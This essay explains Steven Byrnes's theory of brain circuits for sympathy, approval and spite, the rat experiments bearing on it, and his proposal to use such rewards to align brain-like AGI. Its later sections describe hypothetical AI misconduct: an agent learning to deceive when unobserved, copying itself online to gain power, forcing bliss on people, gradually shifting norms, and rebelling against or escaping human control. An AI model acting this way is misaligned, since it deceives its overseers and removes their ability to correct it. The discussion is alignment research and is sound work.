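Byrnes calls this brief reading a transient empathetic simulation. It lasts a fraction of a second and is as involuntary as recognising a chair. Ordinary empathy lasts longer and involves coming to feel what the other person feels, which the brief reading doesn't require. The brief reading can lead to cruelty as easily as to kindness, since a person has to register a rival's misery to enjoy it. It covers only feelings, because a hardwired circuit already has signals for pain and pleasure but can't use the fact that Zoe is looking at a saxophone.

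The pause in learning is essential. If the concept finder kept learning while a person looked at a sad friend, it would learn that the friend is often sad when the person isn't, and it would stop responding. Byrnes therefore doesn't expect empathy to arise just because people use the same concepts for their own feelings and other people's.

### From another person's feeling to reward

Two further quantities turn this reading into a motive. One is a setting for whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. The other is arousal, the momentary jolt of alertness that a person feels on noticing someone important. Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram, but a simple product captures most of it:

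R = g × F × A × P

Here P is how the other person seems to feel, positive for pleasure and negative for displeasure. F is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, A is arousal, and g is 1 during the social attention reflex and 0 otherwise. Suppose a neighbour seems upset, with P at −0.5, F at 0.8 and A at 1. The reward is −0.4, a mild punishment. If a boss one likes equally well seems just as upset, A might be 2 and the reward −0.8. If an enemy seems just as upset, with F at −0.8 and A at 1, the reward is 0.4. Byrnes adds that the real relationship is probably not a pure product, because very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

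The sign of F determines whether the circuit produces compassion or spite, but how the sign is set is one of the least developed parts of the theory. Byrnes suggests that the setting for a particular person drifts towards "friend" when good things happen around that person, such as when they repeatedly supply food. He suggests that many other innate circuits also affect the setting, but leaves them for later work.

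*Social drives 1*, which Byrnes published in November 2025, divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, based on the friend-or-enemy setting and whether the other person is thinking about oneself.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: pleasure when a friend seems happy, displeasure when a friend seems to suffer | Approval Reward: pleasure when a friend seems to think well of oneself, displeasure when a friend seems to think badly of oneself |
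| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: pleasure when an enemy seems to suffer, displeasure when an enemy seems happy | Provocation Reward: pleasure when one seems to be annoying an enemy, which encourages picking fights |

The circuit has no separate detector for what the other person is thinking about. Byrnes argues that it doesn't need one, because the reflex fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact, says hello or holds a conversation with the learner, and is usually thinking about the learner. The learner then finds "Zoe is happy with me" more rewarding than "Zoe is happy". This would explain how one circuit could produce both compassion and a craving for admiration.

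Byrnes's proposal would also explain why compassion and the desire for admiration vary separately from person to person. Someone who barely reacts to a stranger in the corner of her eye, but reacts reliably to eye contact, would get most of her training from people who are looking at her, and would end up wanting admiration more than she feels compassion. Byrnes suggests that many autistic people have the opposite pattern because they react strongly to people nearby but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. He offers this tentatively, based on his reading of autism rather than on measurements of the circuit.

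### An episode in a café

Suppose that Tom is reading in a café, rather hungry, when his friend Zoe comes in after failing her driving test.

1. Detectors in Tom's brainstem respond to her walk and face and trigger the social attention reflex. He looks up and stops thinking about his book. For a fraction of a second he also stops attending to his hunger.
2. He recognises Zoe and sees her slumped shoulders. From experience, his cortex associates that posture with misery, so the concept of misery becomes active.
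3. The concept finder, which learned from Tom's own miseries, signals displeasure. The gate is open, so the signal reaches the circuit.
4. Zoe is a friend, so the circuit issues a punishment, scaled by how much she matters to him. This is Sympathy Reward with a negative sign.
5. Tom thinks of buying her a coffee and imagines her cheering up. That thought brings a small reward, and he gets up.

When Tom brings the coffee, Zoe looks at him and smiles. The circuit fires again, but this time she is thinking about him, so the pleasure counts as Approval Reward. Byrnes thinks this is why people often feel better after helping someone than they did before noticing the problem, whereas sympathy alone would only restore their earlier mood.

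If Tom hated Zoe, the first three steps would be the same. The negative setting would then turn her misery into a reward, and he might ask her loudly how the test had gone.

### The spider and the absent friend

In step 5, Tom gets a reward for something that hasn't happened. Byrnes gives a more striking case, in which someone realises that a confusing remark an important person made an hour ago was a compliment. They feel pleasure when they realise this, although nothing around them has changed.

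Byrnes explains how this works with the example of a spider. A large spider nearby is dangerous whether or not it is in view. The genome can build a crude detector for a visible spider, but nothing can directly detect a hidden one. If a learner is punished only when the detector fires, the punishment stops when it sees a spider and closes its eyes. For a while it may still avoid hidden spiders because the two situations are similar, but it will soon learn to tell them apart and conclude that hidden spiders are harmless.

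Byrnes's model avoids this by placing a thought assessor ahead of the reward signal. The assessor has learned to connect the concept of a spider with the innate reaction, and its output can trigger that reaction. Someone who believes a spider is behind her therefore gets an actual punishment signal, even with her eyes closed, and this keeps teaching her that hidden spiders are bad.

The same arrangement lets people care about friends who are somewhere else. If Tom hears that Zoe is ill abroad, the thought of her can trigger the social attention reflex, and the thought of her illness can produce the signal for displeasure. If thoughts alone couldn't do this, his concern might fade whenever she left the room, because her suffering would no longer displease him.

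Sympathy Reward's punishments also give people a reason to think about something else. Byrnes accepts that people often escape the punishments this way, and finds it harder to explain why they don't always do so. He suggests that anxiety keeps their attention on the problem, and that Approval Reward makes it pleasant to be a compassionate person.

### How much of this is established

Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the thought assessors, and fairly confident about the roles of attention and empathetic simulation. He describes the specific social circuits as speculative and "oversimplified at best". Others would consider fewer of these parts well established, since his view that the cortex learns from scratch is disputed.

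Although some social circuits in the rodent hypothalamus are known, nobody has identified the social attention reflex, the concept finder or the gate. Byrnes's best guess for the reflex is a cell group in the medial preoptic hypothalamus. He expects the friend-or-enemy setting to consist of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, like those for hunger and fullness, probably somewhere in the medial hypothalamus. He lists several parts of the cortex as possible locations for the concept finder but says he doesn't know.

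His account has also changed in substance. His earlier chapter uses envy as a simple example of a reaction to someone else's happiness. In a later exchange with a reader, he says he no longer thinks envy is a social instinct, and attributes it to frustration at being reminded of something one can't have. He also used to believe that the more people admire someone, the more they want that person's admiration. He now thinks this desire depends on how much seems to be at stake. These revisions are reasonable, but they came mostly from further thought about everyday life, much of which a flexible theory can fit.

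### Rats that free their companions

The best-known evidence that animals help others in distress comes from *Helping a cagemate in need* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason, 2011). The researchers put a rat in an arena with its cagemate, which was shut in a narrow tube. The free rat could open the tube by tipping over its door, but had not been trained to. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door quickly and regularly, after about a week on average. Only 5 of 40 did so in the control groups, where the tube was empty or held a toy rat, or where a second rat was already free behind a screen.

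The researchers then tested whether the rats just wanted company by having the door release the trapped rat into a separate arena, where the two couldn't meet. Nine rats kept opening the door for a cagemate for about a month, but eventually stopped opening it when the tube was empty. In another test, rats opened a tube holding a cagemate about as quickly as one holding five chocolate chips, and left the freed rat 1.5 chips on average.

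Later experiments give mixed evidence on whether rodents free trapped cagemates in order to help them. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, confirmed that rats already taught to open the door did so more often and faster for a cagemate than for an empty tube. But in *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* (2020), rats that had freed others many times went on opening the box when it was empty. A 2019 study of mice, *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint Tool*, attributes the behaviour to interest in the device. Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, question whether the trapped animal needs rescuing. Their hamsters chose to spend time near the tube and kept entering it even after repeatedly being locked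 inside for 15 minutes. This may not apply to rats, which gave more alarm calls in the original study when one of them was trapped.

The original study concludes only that the rats act to end distress, which might be the trapped rat's or their own. Byrnes cites a 2014 experiment in which rats freed only the rats they were friendly towards, which resembles his friend-or-enemy setting. But he points out that none of these results requires an empathetic simulation, since rats might have an innate liking for the squeaks of a happy rat. He also knows of no good evidence that rats will go out of their way to make an enemy suffer, so this research doesn't support the spite half of the circuit.

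### Rats that avoid causing pain

Experiments on avoiding harm come closer to his mechanism. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020) let 24 rats choose between two levers that each delivered one sugar pellet. Once a rat had shown which lever it preferred, that lever also began to shock a rat next door for one second. Nine of the 24 significantly reduced their use of the lever, by 25 to 80 per cent. Only one of 14 did so when there were no shocks. None of eight did so when the neighbour was shocked at times unrelated to the levers, so the sight of a distressed neighbour was not enough to change their choices.

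The rats' concern was limited. Some gave up a second pellet to spare their neighbour, but none of the 11 rats that stood to lose two out of three pellets switched significantly. Rats trained much longer on their preferred lever also showed no significant change. According to the review *Exploring rodent prosociality* (2025), females gave more shocks than males in a later replication by other researchers, in which sparing the neighbour meant getting no food at all. The 2020 study had found no difference between the sexes.

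All 24 rats had received four shocks before the test. In a group of 14 that hadn't, only two switched, and Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues found no significant change in the group as a whole. Byrnes's concept finder would produce this result, since it learns what pain is from the animal's own pain. The researchers also eliminated the switching by injecting a neuron-silencing drug into the anterior cingulate cortex, an area that responds both to a rat's own pain and to another rat's distress. Byrnes suggests the cingulate cortex as one possible location for the concept finder.

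Neither finding is decisive. A rat that has received shocks has probably also heard its own squeaks, and may have learned to associate squeaks with pain. It could then dislike the neighbour's squeak as a warning, without representing what the neighbour feels. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would need a cue that shows the rat another animal is in pain but has never accompanied the rat's own pain.

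### The circuit for loneliness

The isolation circuit that Catherine Dulac's laboratory found in mice is the clearest example of a hardwired social drive. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days and measured how much they interacted when reunited. In all six strains tested, the mice interacted more after isolation than before. In the most sensitive strain, an hour together satisfied the need built up over five days.

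The researchers used miniature microscopes to record from neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus of the hypothalamus. One group was active while a mouse was alone and stopped firing when company arrived, and a different group became active at the reunion. The researchers then used light to switch the first group on and off. Mice that already had company sought more of it when these neurons were on, and avoided a chamber where the light switched the neurons on. Isolated mice interacted less at the reunion if these neurons had been switched off beforehand.

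These cells are in the region where Byrnes would look for his reflex. However, he regards loneliness as a separate drive from the compassion circuit, and the symbol-grounding problem for loneliness is much easier. Liu and colleagues found that mice rely on touch to tell whether they have company, so touch can supply the correct answer for loneliness, much as taste does for salt.

### Would the wrong thoughts get linked?

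In an exchange that Byrnes posted under his paper, one critic argued that the control of learning would not be selective enough. When a person sees a spider in a dark corner, the cortex also represents many other things, such as the corner, a companion standing nearby and the feel of the person's clothes. The critic said that, on Byrnes's account, the person should come to fear all of them.

Byrnes replied that attention shifts perhaps ten times a second, and that the reflex keeps people mostly thinking about the spider when the learning happens. The critic then imagined a spider landing on an exercise bike in a basement. Someone watching it would be looking straight at the bike, but would surely not become afraid of exercise bikes.

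Byrnes then conceded that the person does learn something about the bike, though he now thinks it is too weak to notice. The bike, the basement and the dim light each become slight evidence of danger. A different bike in a bright gym would trigger too little of this learned fear to matter, and harmless encounters would gradually erase it. Finding spiders on five bikes in five places would eventually produce a noticeable reaction to bikes.

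Many learning systems behave this way, which makes the objection less damaging for spiders. The reply is less reassuring for social feelings, because people can't check those predictions as easily. Someone who walks past a harmless exercise bike learns that it is harmless, but someone who has misread a quiet colleague as hostile may avoid him and never discover the mistake. The reply also depends on associations too faint to notice, so ordinary experience can't test it.

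Another reader worried that people could cheat: if the thought "she's happy" brings pleasure, they should be able to enjoy it at will by telling themselves that a miserable friend is happy. Byrnes answered that people can't just choose what to believe, although they do sometimes talk themselves into a belief. He also said that wishing to believe something doesn't overlap with believing it in the way that would trigger the reward. He declined to explain why, because he doesn't want to discuss those details of brain algorithms in public, so outsiders can't assess that part of his reply.

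### What could test it

Psychological experiments are unlikely to settle whether the theory is right. One reader of *Social drives 1* proposed recording the brow and cheek muscles of people as they switched between admiring and condemning the same person, to see whether the friend-or-enemy setting flips as Byrnes claims. Byrnes doubted that almost any study of this kind would be worth the time, because he could easily explain either result. But this also means that neither result would support the theory.

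Byrnes is more hopeful about tracing the brain's wiring. A researcher could find one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, follow its outputs and study each target as a candidate for the social attention reflex. A connectome, a complete map of a brain's neural connections, would make this much faster. Byrnes thinks a full mouse connectome is possible within years and that, with enough funding, a human one could arrive before AGI. His theory predicts that the detectors for faces, voices and smells converge on a common target, which connects both to the systems that control attention and to the circuits that issue reward. The absence of such a target would be strong evidence against the theory. Researchers who found one would still have to record from it in living animals, because a wiring diagram doesn't show when a gate opens or when a predictor stops learning.

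Some of the tools may come from broader research on using neuroscience to make AI safer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap by researchers at the Amaranth Foundation, Princeton, MIT and other institutions, evaluates several approaches, including copying the brain's representations and architecture, training AI systems on recordings of brain activity, and using neuroscientists' methods to interpret artificial networks. Much of this work concerns reliability rather than motives. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay by one of the co-authors in The Transmitter, gives the example of a program that mistakes a chihuahua for a microwave after someone adds invisible noise to the photograph.

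The same essay lists how people simulate other minds to cooperate as an open question. Byrnes's circuit addresses only part of that question, since it responds to what others seem to feel, not what they think. The essay recommends large-scale tools for mapping circuits neuron by neuron and for recording activity across the whole human brain. Such recordings could show whether noticing someone else's pain briefly activates the patterns that represent one's own, and whether attention to one's own body drops at that moment. They would need high time resolution, since Byrnes expects the whole event to last a fraction of a second.

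## Sympathy and approval rewards for an artificial agent

Engineers might be able to build something like Byrnes's proposed brain circuit for compassion and spite before anyone finds the circuit in a living brain. In 2026, Byrnes spent four months working out what would happen if they did, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents his conclusions. He assumes that a research group has built a powerful, ruthless brain-like AGI and that rival groups will have their own within a year or two at most. The group's programmers know they have a problem and ask him what reward function to write. Byrnes, who has called brain-like AGI "a threat model, not a plan", doesn't want anyone to get that far, and his answer to the programmers is untested.

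### Lying and getting caught

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world around it, as nearly every reward function in the research literature does. His argument starts with a penalty for lying that applies only when someone notices the lie. *Reward Function Design* describes what he thinks such a reward function will do to a capable agent. At first, the agent breaks a rule in some small, deniable way and gets what it wanted. No penalty follows, so the learning algorithm makes the agent slightly more inclined to break rules unseen. After enough repetitions, the agent has a general desire to do so, and one day it sees a chance to copy itself onto the internet and start gathering money and power. Until then, it may have looked just as honest as an agent that really disliked lying.

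Better surveillance may not solve this. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes (2025) imagines someone secretly pressing a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. Byrnes thinks the robot would come to want people to notice it following the rules, and would stay deceptive underneath. His 2026 FAQ, *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, explains why with the example of a reward that arrives when a supervisor smiles. The smile comes just before the reward, predicts it better than real niceness does, and is an easier idea to learn. These reasons are weaker if the checks are random and well hidden, because the agent can't tell which of its good deeds someone saw. They become strong again once the agent is clever enough to work out where the checks are.

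Byrnes therefore wants the reward to depend on what the agent is thinking. If the code could detect a thought such as "she'll believe this, and it's false", it could punish the agent whether or not the lie was ever discovered. He believes human social drives work roughly like this. A few AI systems already have rewards that depend on the agent's internal state, such as curiosity rewards, which an agent gets for encountering things its model failed to predict. A curiosity reward doesn't make an agent kinder, so it also matters which thoughts the code rewards.

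### Omega and the aliens

To show how much difference this makes, Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being called Omega who hates aliens. On the first day, Omega offers him a button that would put an annoying speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away to ever exchange signals with him. If he presses it, Omega will permanently protect 100,000 people from HIV, and nobody will ever know what he did. Byrnes presses the button. Omega comes back every day with a worse deal, and by the tenth day Byrnes refuses, because the button would vaporise a planet of billions of happy, peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse.

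The agent in the lab gets a series of similar offers, each free of consequences for it and a little more antisocial than the last. It accepts them all, and each success makes it more willing to accept the next. Byrnes thinks he avoids this pattern because pressing the button does have a consequence for him. He would know what had happened to the aliens, and that thought would trigger a punishment signal as real as the one from a stubbed toe. The agent gets no such signal, because its reward function responds only to misdeeds that someone detects.

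The aliens have no faces and communicate by gurgling, so they wouldn't trigger any of the innate detectors that trained Byrnes's compassion. His explanation is that the predictor that recognises other beings learns only when people are physically present. At other times it responds to his thoughts without learning from them. This would explain why most people don't gradually learn that they can benefit from cheating friends who are out of sight.

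He first thought this pause in learning was a large part of why people are not ruthless. He calls continual correction "sculpting" because it shapes an agent's desires to fit the reward function. An over-sculpted agent fits the function so closely that it exploits the function's mistakes, which an under-sculpted agent does not do. In the *Notes*, he says he overstated the connection between the pause and kindness. Stopping the updates produces things like phobias and risk aversion, but refusing Omega's offer requires a reward aimed at the right target, in this case the belief that the aliens are happy.

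The scenario explains the proposal well but is weak evidence for it, since Byrnes is predicting his own behaviour. His refusal might also come from pride. Someone who couldn't bear to be the kind of person who trades a planet for a drink would refuse even without feeling much for aliens. A designer would have to know whether sympathy or pride motivated the refusal, because they require different rewards.

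### Three ingredients

Byrnes would include Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out the two rewards that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights. In code, this could be as simple as fixing the friend-or-enemy setting to always be positive. He doesn't think an AI needs spite to stand up to bullies, since sympathy for the victims would be reason enough. But an AI that uses its own feelings to understand other people's may not recognise spite if it has none. He considers keeping spite at a very low level or only during training. One commenter doubted that engineers could separate the friendly rewards from the hostile ones, and expected a more capable system to resist the attempt more strongly.

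The AI also needs concepts of human feelings, with labels that the reward code can read. Byrnes sees three ways to provide them:

- **Copying the brain.** The AI has humanlike emotions, forms concepts of them, and has a learned predictor that links those concepts to the emotions.
- **Searching the network.** The AI watches people, for instance on YouTube, until it has its own concepts of what they feel. Programmers then find those concepts inside it and label them.
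- **Building by hand.** Programmers write this part of the AI's knowledge themselves.

He leans towards searching the network. He suspects that building by hand doesn't even make sense, because the hard part of a concept like misery is its links to everything else in the world, such as slumped shoulders and cancelled dinners, and the AI has to learn those links. All three would be easier with a full working model of human emotions and moods, which nobody has.

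The search has a weakness that Byrnes describes in his FAQ. When researchers look for the image that most strongly activates an image classifier's "dog" output, they get bizarre patterns instead of a dog. He concludes that an agent whose motives rest on a trained model will pursue nonsensical goals once it is good enough at planning. An AI's labelled concept of happiness is also learned, so some very strange situation might activate it more than any happy person does. If Byrnes is right about human brains, they have the same weakness, but people can't search nearly as widely for ways to exploit it.

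The next ingredient makes the AI use these concepts whenever it notices or thinks about a person. The only plausible way Byrnes knows of is to copy the brain. Detectors for faces and voices would draw the AI's attention to people, and a small reward would encourage it to keep attending to them. Ordinary machine learning can supply the detectors. Byrnes would tune them to humans only, and he expects animals to do well anyway because most people want that when it requires no sacrifice. Animals would be poorly protected when it does require one.

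The last ingredient connects those thoughts to the rewards. Videos can train Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because the people in them never react to the AI. To train Approval Reward, Byrnes suggests plain conversation, in which someone sets a problem, the AI solves it and the person says "great!" Programmers could use a video classifier to decide whose approval counts, which Byrnes notes is more control than parents have over whom their teenagers admire.

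### Why sympathy isn't enough

Sympathy Reward alone would make the AI want people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure. A powerful AI could achieve this by strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip, or by killing everyone and filling the universe with whatever matter feels the most pleasure. Byrnes calls this "bliss-maxxing". He can imagine worse futures, but he wants people to be able to go on living a normal life if they would like to. Such an AI would give their objections little weight, because it would treat a protest as a moment of displeasure that the drug soon ends.

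Byrnes also doubts that people could safely use a ruthless AI as an adviser. If they ask it for a plan to make superintelligence safe and it wants them to like its answer now, it will give them whatever plan sounds best, and experts in the field disagree so much that some must already find wrong plans convincing. If it wants them to be pleased in the long run, it has a reason to take control and change what pleases them. He would therefore add scrupulous honesty and sincere helpfulness, which he thinks have to come from the AI's pride in having those traits.

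Byrnes traces human pride to Approval Reward. A thought can set off the reward, so just imagining a friend's pleased reaction brings a fainter version of it. He suspects that some people do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without realising it, and call the result pride. For example, a man whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud when he puts on a pair, and again when he mocks a stranger for wearing skinny ones.

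This would also explain how people stick to long plans. A woman saving for a car she'll buy in three months gets some of her reward before then, because she enjoys being someone who saves and probably tells her friends how it is going.

Byrnes thinks pride could make an AI safer because it can attach to how the AI acts, not only to what it achieves. If the AI has an outcome-directed desire, such as impressing someone tomorrow, lying may be the best way to satisfy it. If it wants to be honest, lying violates that desire immediately. He makes the distinction precise with an imaginary AI that wants the universe to contain many paperclips and also wants humans to remain in control. An AI that only wanted humans to end up in control could seize power now and give it back later. Wanting humans to remain in control rules this out, because they would lose control in the meantime.

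The simplest version of such an agent scores each plan by adding the two kinds of desire together:

S = a × O + b × V

O is how good the plan's outcome looks to the agent, V is how well the plan fits the kind of agent it wants to be, and a and b are weights. Byrnes wants both terms because he thinks an AI with no desires about the future would achieve very little.

### Caring about the wrong things

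The AI might apply its sympathy too narrowly or too widely. If it sees people the way most people see bacteria, it won't care what happens to them. If it worries about teddy bears, it may devote resources to their welfare that could have helped beings that can suffer.

Human experience gives some reason for hope, because innate detectors reliably lead people to care about their families and not about bacteria, and engineers could choose an AI's detectors deliberately. But people disagree about the cases in between, and they change their minds. Someone may think of bees as little machines until a blog post or a few admired friends persuade him to care about them. People also have a motive to limit whom they care about, because another person's suffering stops hurting them once they decide that it doesn't matter. An AI with Sympathy Reward would have the same motive, even if its detectors were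 good.

One commenter added that concern might fade with distance instead of stopping at a sharp boundary. An AI built to protect a nation's security might care a great deal about its citizens, a little about their allies and hardly at all about anyone else. The commenter suggested that the rate matters, and that concern should fall with the square of distance rather than the fourth power. Someone ten times as distant would then count for a hundredth as much, rather than a ten-thousandth.

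### When nobody could catch it

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time over whether Approval Reward would restrain an AI much more powerful than the people around it. He writes this part of the *Notes* as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist thinks that decency depends on a small chance of exposure. Byrnes is unusually scrupulous about honesty, and when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. He can imagine this because it could happen. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would ever uncover, so imagining being caught would make no sense and have no effect. An AI that craved admiration could also brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more than any human can now. On this view, Approval Reward makes people cooperate only because they are about equally powerful and can shame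 each other.

The optimist replies that people also live up to the standards of those who can't catch them. Some care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and people don't try to brainwash a cartoon character into approving of them. On closer inspection, Byrnes finds that his own honesty also fits the pessimist's account badly. He dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public if he is sure he's right. He fears failing to be honest and correct, which bothers him in private too.

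The pessimist answers that pride may need occasional contact with reality to last, because people start behaving badly when they are cut off from others or have unchecked power over them. "Where human kindness comes from and when it fails" tests this claim against the evidence. The optimist suggests that engineers could find out why people need this contact and build an AI that doesn't. A commenter supported the pessimist by suggesting that confidence in being right includes expecting other people to agree eventually.

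Byrnes believes that some virtue-like motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI acquires them in a particular way. His main evidence is his own feelings about honesty, but he developed those feelings among people who could catch him being dishonest, so they can't show how he would behave if nobody could catch him.

### How outcomes might win

An outcome-directed desire can also gradually undermine a virtue-like one. The pessimist imagines an AI that wants everyone in permanent bliss but also wants to respect social norms. It never breaks a norm, but over the years it nudges the norms, perhaps without meaning to, until people accept drugs that provide it. Safety researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem: an agent that can't use its preferred plan switches to the most similar one still available.

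Suppose that a and b are both 1 and that the AI scores three plans like this:

| Plan | Outcome (O) | Fit with self-image (V) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug everyone by force | 10 | −9 | 1 |
| Help people with what they ask for | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Shift norms until people accept the drugs | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The slow plan scores highest because no single step looks bad. The optimist objects that this assumes the AI's virtuous side is stupid. An AI that can plan for decades can also see that its own behaviour is changing people's values and decide it doesn't want to be that kind of influence. If that lowers the slow plan's V to −7, its total falls to 2 and helping people scores highest.

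In Byrnes's dialogue, the pessimist points out that human cultures have drifted a long way without anyone noticing. The optimist replies that nobody was in charge of those cultures, whereas a single dominant AI could look ahead. The pessimist complains that the optimist wants a virtuous AI to ignore consequences when that makes it safe, but to foresee them when that makes it wise. The optimist admits to wanting some of both. An AI could see its life as a story and want to be a good character in it, both in how it acts now and in how it affects the future.

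The optimist also argues that some strength of Sympathy Reward must work. If it is extremely strong, the AI forces bliss on everyone, and if it is extremely weak, it has no effect, so some strength in between should do some good without overriding everything else. With the corrected scores in the example, helping people ranks first as long as the weight a stays below about 2.2.

That range may shift, however, because a more capable planner will find plans with much better outcomes by its own standards. If it found a way to force bliss on people that scored 100 for outcome instead of 10, the same weights would favour force by a wide margin unless its aversion to the plan grew as well. The designers would need to choose weights that keep the balance even for plans nobody has thought of yet. Byrnes concludes that the problem isn't hopeless in principle but could easily happen in practice.

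The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's virtues don't have to resemble human ones, as long as they produce safe behaviour in the situations the AI actually meets where it could go rogue. It concedes that this doesn't resolve the worry about unblocked strategies. Still, if the argument is right, engineers could look for restraints that are easier to check than pride.

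### Two routes to pride

Because so much depends on what the AI is proud of, Byrnes asks how people come to be proud of things. His example is Bob, who becomes a wine connoisseur.

On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine. When Bob talks about wine, his friends look pleased, and he finds that rewarding. Later he gets a little of the same reward by imagining their reaction, and being a wine connoisseur becomes part of how he sees himself.

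On the "desire-first" route, Bob loves the taste of wine. Other enthusiasts excite him because wine does, so he comes to admire them, and Approval Reward then makes him proud to be the sort of person they would admire. Byrnes thinks a second mechanism may contribute, in which Bob's own pleasure in wine spills over into his thoughts about how other people see him. He used to describe this as a mistaken belief that others share one's tastes, which a smart AI would soon correct. He now suspects it is cross-talk between thoughts and involves no false belief, in which case it could survive in a very intelligent agent. He is unsure of the details and thinks they are important to settle.

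Byrnes prefers a desire-first approach for an AI. Programmers could choose a person, say Hugh, whose approval the AI wants, but they couldn't easily choose how it would get that approval. Hugh sometimes approves of honest work and sometimes of flattery. His approval is common to both, so the AI would learn to seek it. Stopping the AI's learning early, while it was still honest, probably wouldn't help, because he expects an AI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest.

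He would start from a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. Any capable agent has practical reasons to avoid confusion, but that alone wouldn't make it truthful with others. He thinks this desire, combined with Approval Reward, could grow into pride in being clear and honest with people, and he believes this is how he came to be so scrupulous himself. He would still include approval from real people, because they are who the AI should share its discoveries with, and because wanting their approval encourages respect for fairness, even though it also encourages flattery.

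Byrnes admits nobody starting from scratch would design honesty this way. His pessimist compares the plan to a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly complicated device for a simple job, and doubts it would keep working when the AI gained new powers. His optimist hopes the plan is an example of a simpler principle that researchers haven't yet recognised.

Byrnes plans to study why people's personalities differ to find out how such traits develop, on the theory that people's innate drives vary in strength. A commenter who had looked into this warned that research linking personality to genes or the brain is sparse and scattered, and that Byrnes might find nothing.

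### The disagreeable nerd

Byrnes would use these rewards to build an AI that is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would want to understand the dangers of superintelligence and talk to people about their options. It could read every book and website but not change anything in them, and it might think 100 times as fast as he does. He realises that he is proposing to copy part of his own temperament. He calls this his favourite plan because every alternative he can think of looks worse, but he also says, "I hate it and expect it to fail".

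An AI with this temperament could simply be wrong, since people who share the temperament disagree about almost everything. It could also be right and have no effect. Byrnes expects that stopping everyone else from building a dangerous superintelligence will require drastic and unpopular action, and people may not believe an AI that tells them so. A record of accurate forecasts might make it more credible. Great skill at persuasion would also help, but would be dangerous if the AI was mistaken or dishonest. The AI also has to care about the future enough to work on things that matter, but not so much that it escapes and deals with the problem itself.

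Byrnes compares this with three other designs. An AI that only solved a defined engineering problem might be safer, but he can't think of a problem whose solution would stop other groups. An AI that set out to protect the world by itself probably could stop them, but it would escape human control and the outcome would depend entirely on its values. An obedient assistant would help people with whatever they were already doing, and most of them aren't trying to prevent a catastrophe. He also expects such an assistant to flatter them, because few people think it helpful to keep arguing with someone who wants to drop the subject.

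A commenter proposed a fourth design, based on the report *Risk-Averse AIs* by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. An AI that strongly preferred a small certain gain to a gamble would choose modest pay over an attempt to seize the world, whatever else it wanted. Byrnes answered with a simple example in which the AI can do one of three things about a rival superintelligence that threatens everyone:

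- It can rebel, with a 50 per cent chance of ruling the universe and a 50 per cent chance of destruction.
- It can give advice that sounds good but won't work, collect $500 and be destroyed later.
- It can give honest advice. With probability X, people follow it, and the AI gets $500 and survives. Otherwise it gets nothing and is destroyed.

If X is 50 per cent or less, rebelling beats honest advice however cautious the AI is, because it gives the AI at least as good a chance of survival and a larger reward. Caution might also favour the useless advice, which is certain to be rewarded. The commenter replied that people could let the AI carry out its plans without it having to convince them first, which would raise X to nearly 100 per cent. Byrnes objected that people would then have released an AI that doesn't care about them. The commenter agreed that Byrnes had found a real flaw, but still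 thought the approach could work if people trusted their AIs early enough. Byrnes keeps returning to social drives because he wants an AI that people could safely trust with that much freedom.

### Keep correcting, or stop?

An AI with these rewards would still need correction, and Byrnes has no good answer for how long the correction should continue. For example, people might label the AI's statements as honest or dishonest, and those labels would train its gut reactions.

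If the labelling never stops, the AI ends up over-sculpted. New technology takes it into areas where people misjudge what they see, and their wrong labels train it. For example, it might give a technical answer that misleads people, receive the label "honest", and then find it rewarding to mislead them in the same way again.

If the labelling stops, the AI is under-sculpted, meaning that its reactions stay the same while its understanding continues to develop. For example, it may have learned to react to true sentences as honest. If it later becomes able to predict which true sentences will mislead a person, it would still react to those sentences as honest.

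Byrnes finds the same difficulty with values in general. Unless designers make some of them permanent, such as the belief that torture is bad, nobody can predict what the AI will want after it has learned much more. But permanent values prevent moral progress and may make the AI break when the world changes. Byrnes used to reject one plan after another because each had one of these problems or the other, until he noticed that humanity faces both dilemmas even without AI. If he has to choose, he would mostly let the updates continue and the values develop, as they do in people, and trust the AI to protect what matters to it. The truth-seeking AI would postpone part of the problem, since it talks about new technologies instead of deploying them, but he thinks philosophy alone could drastically change its concepts.

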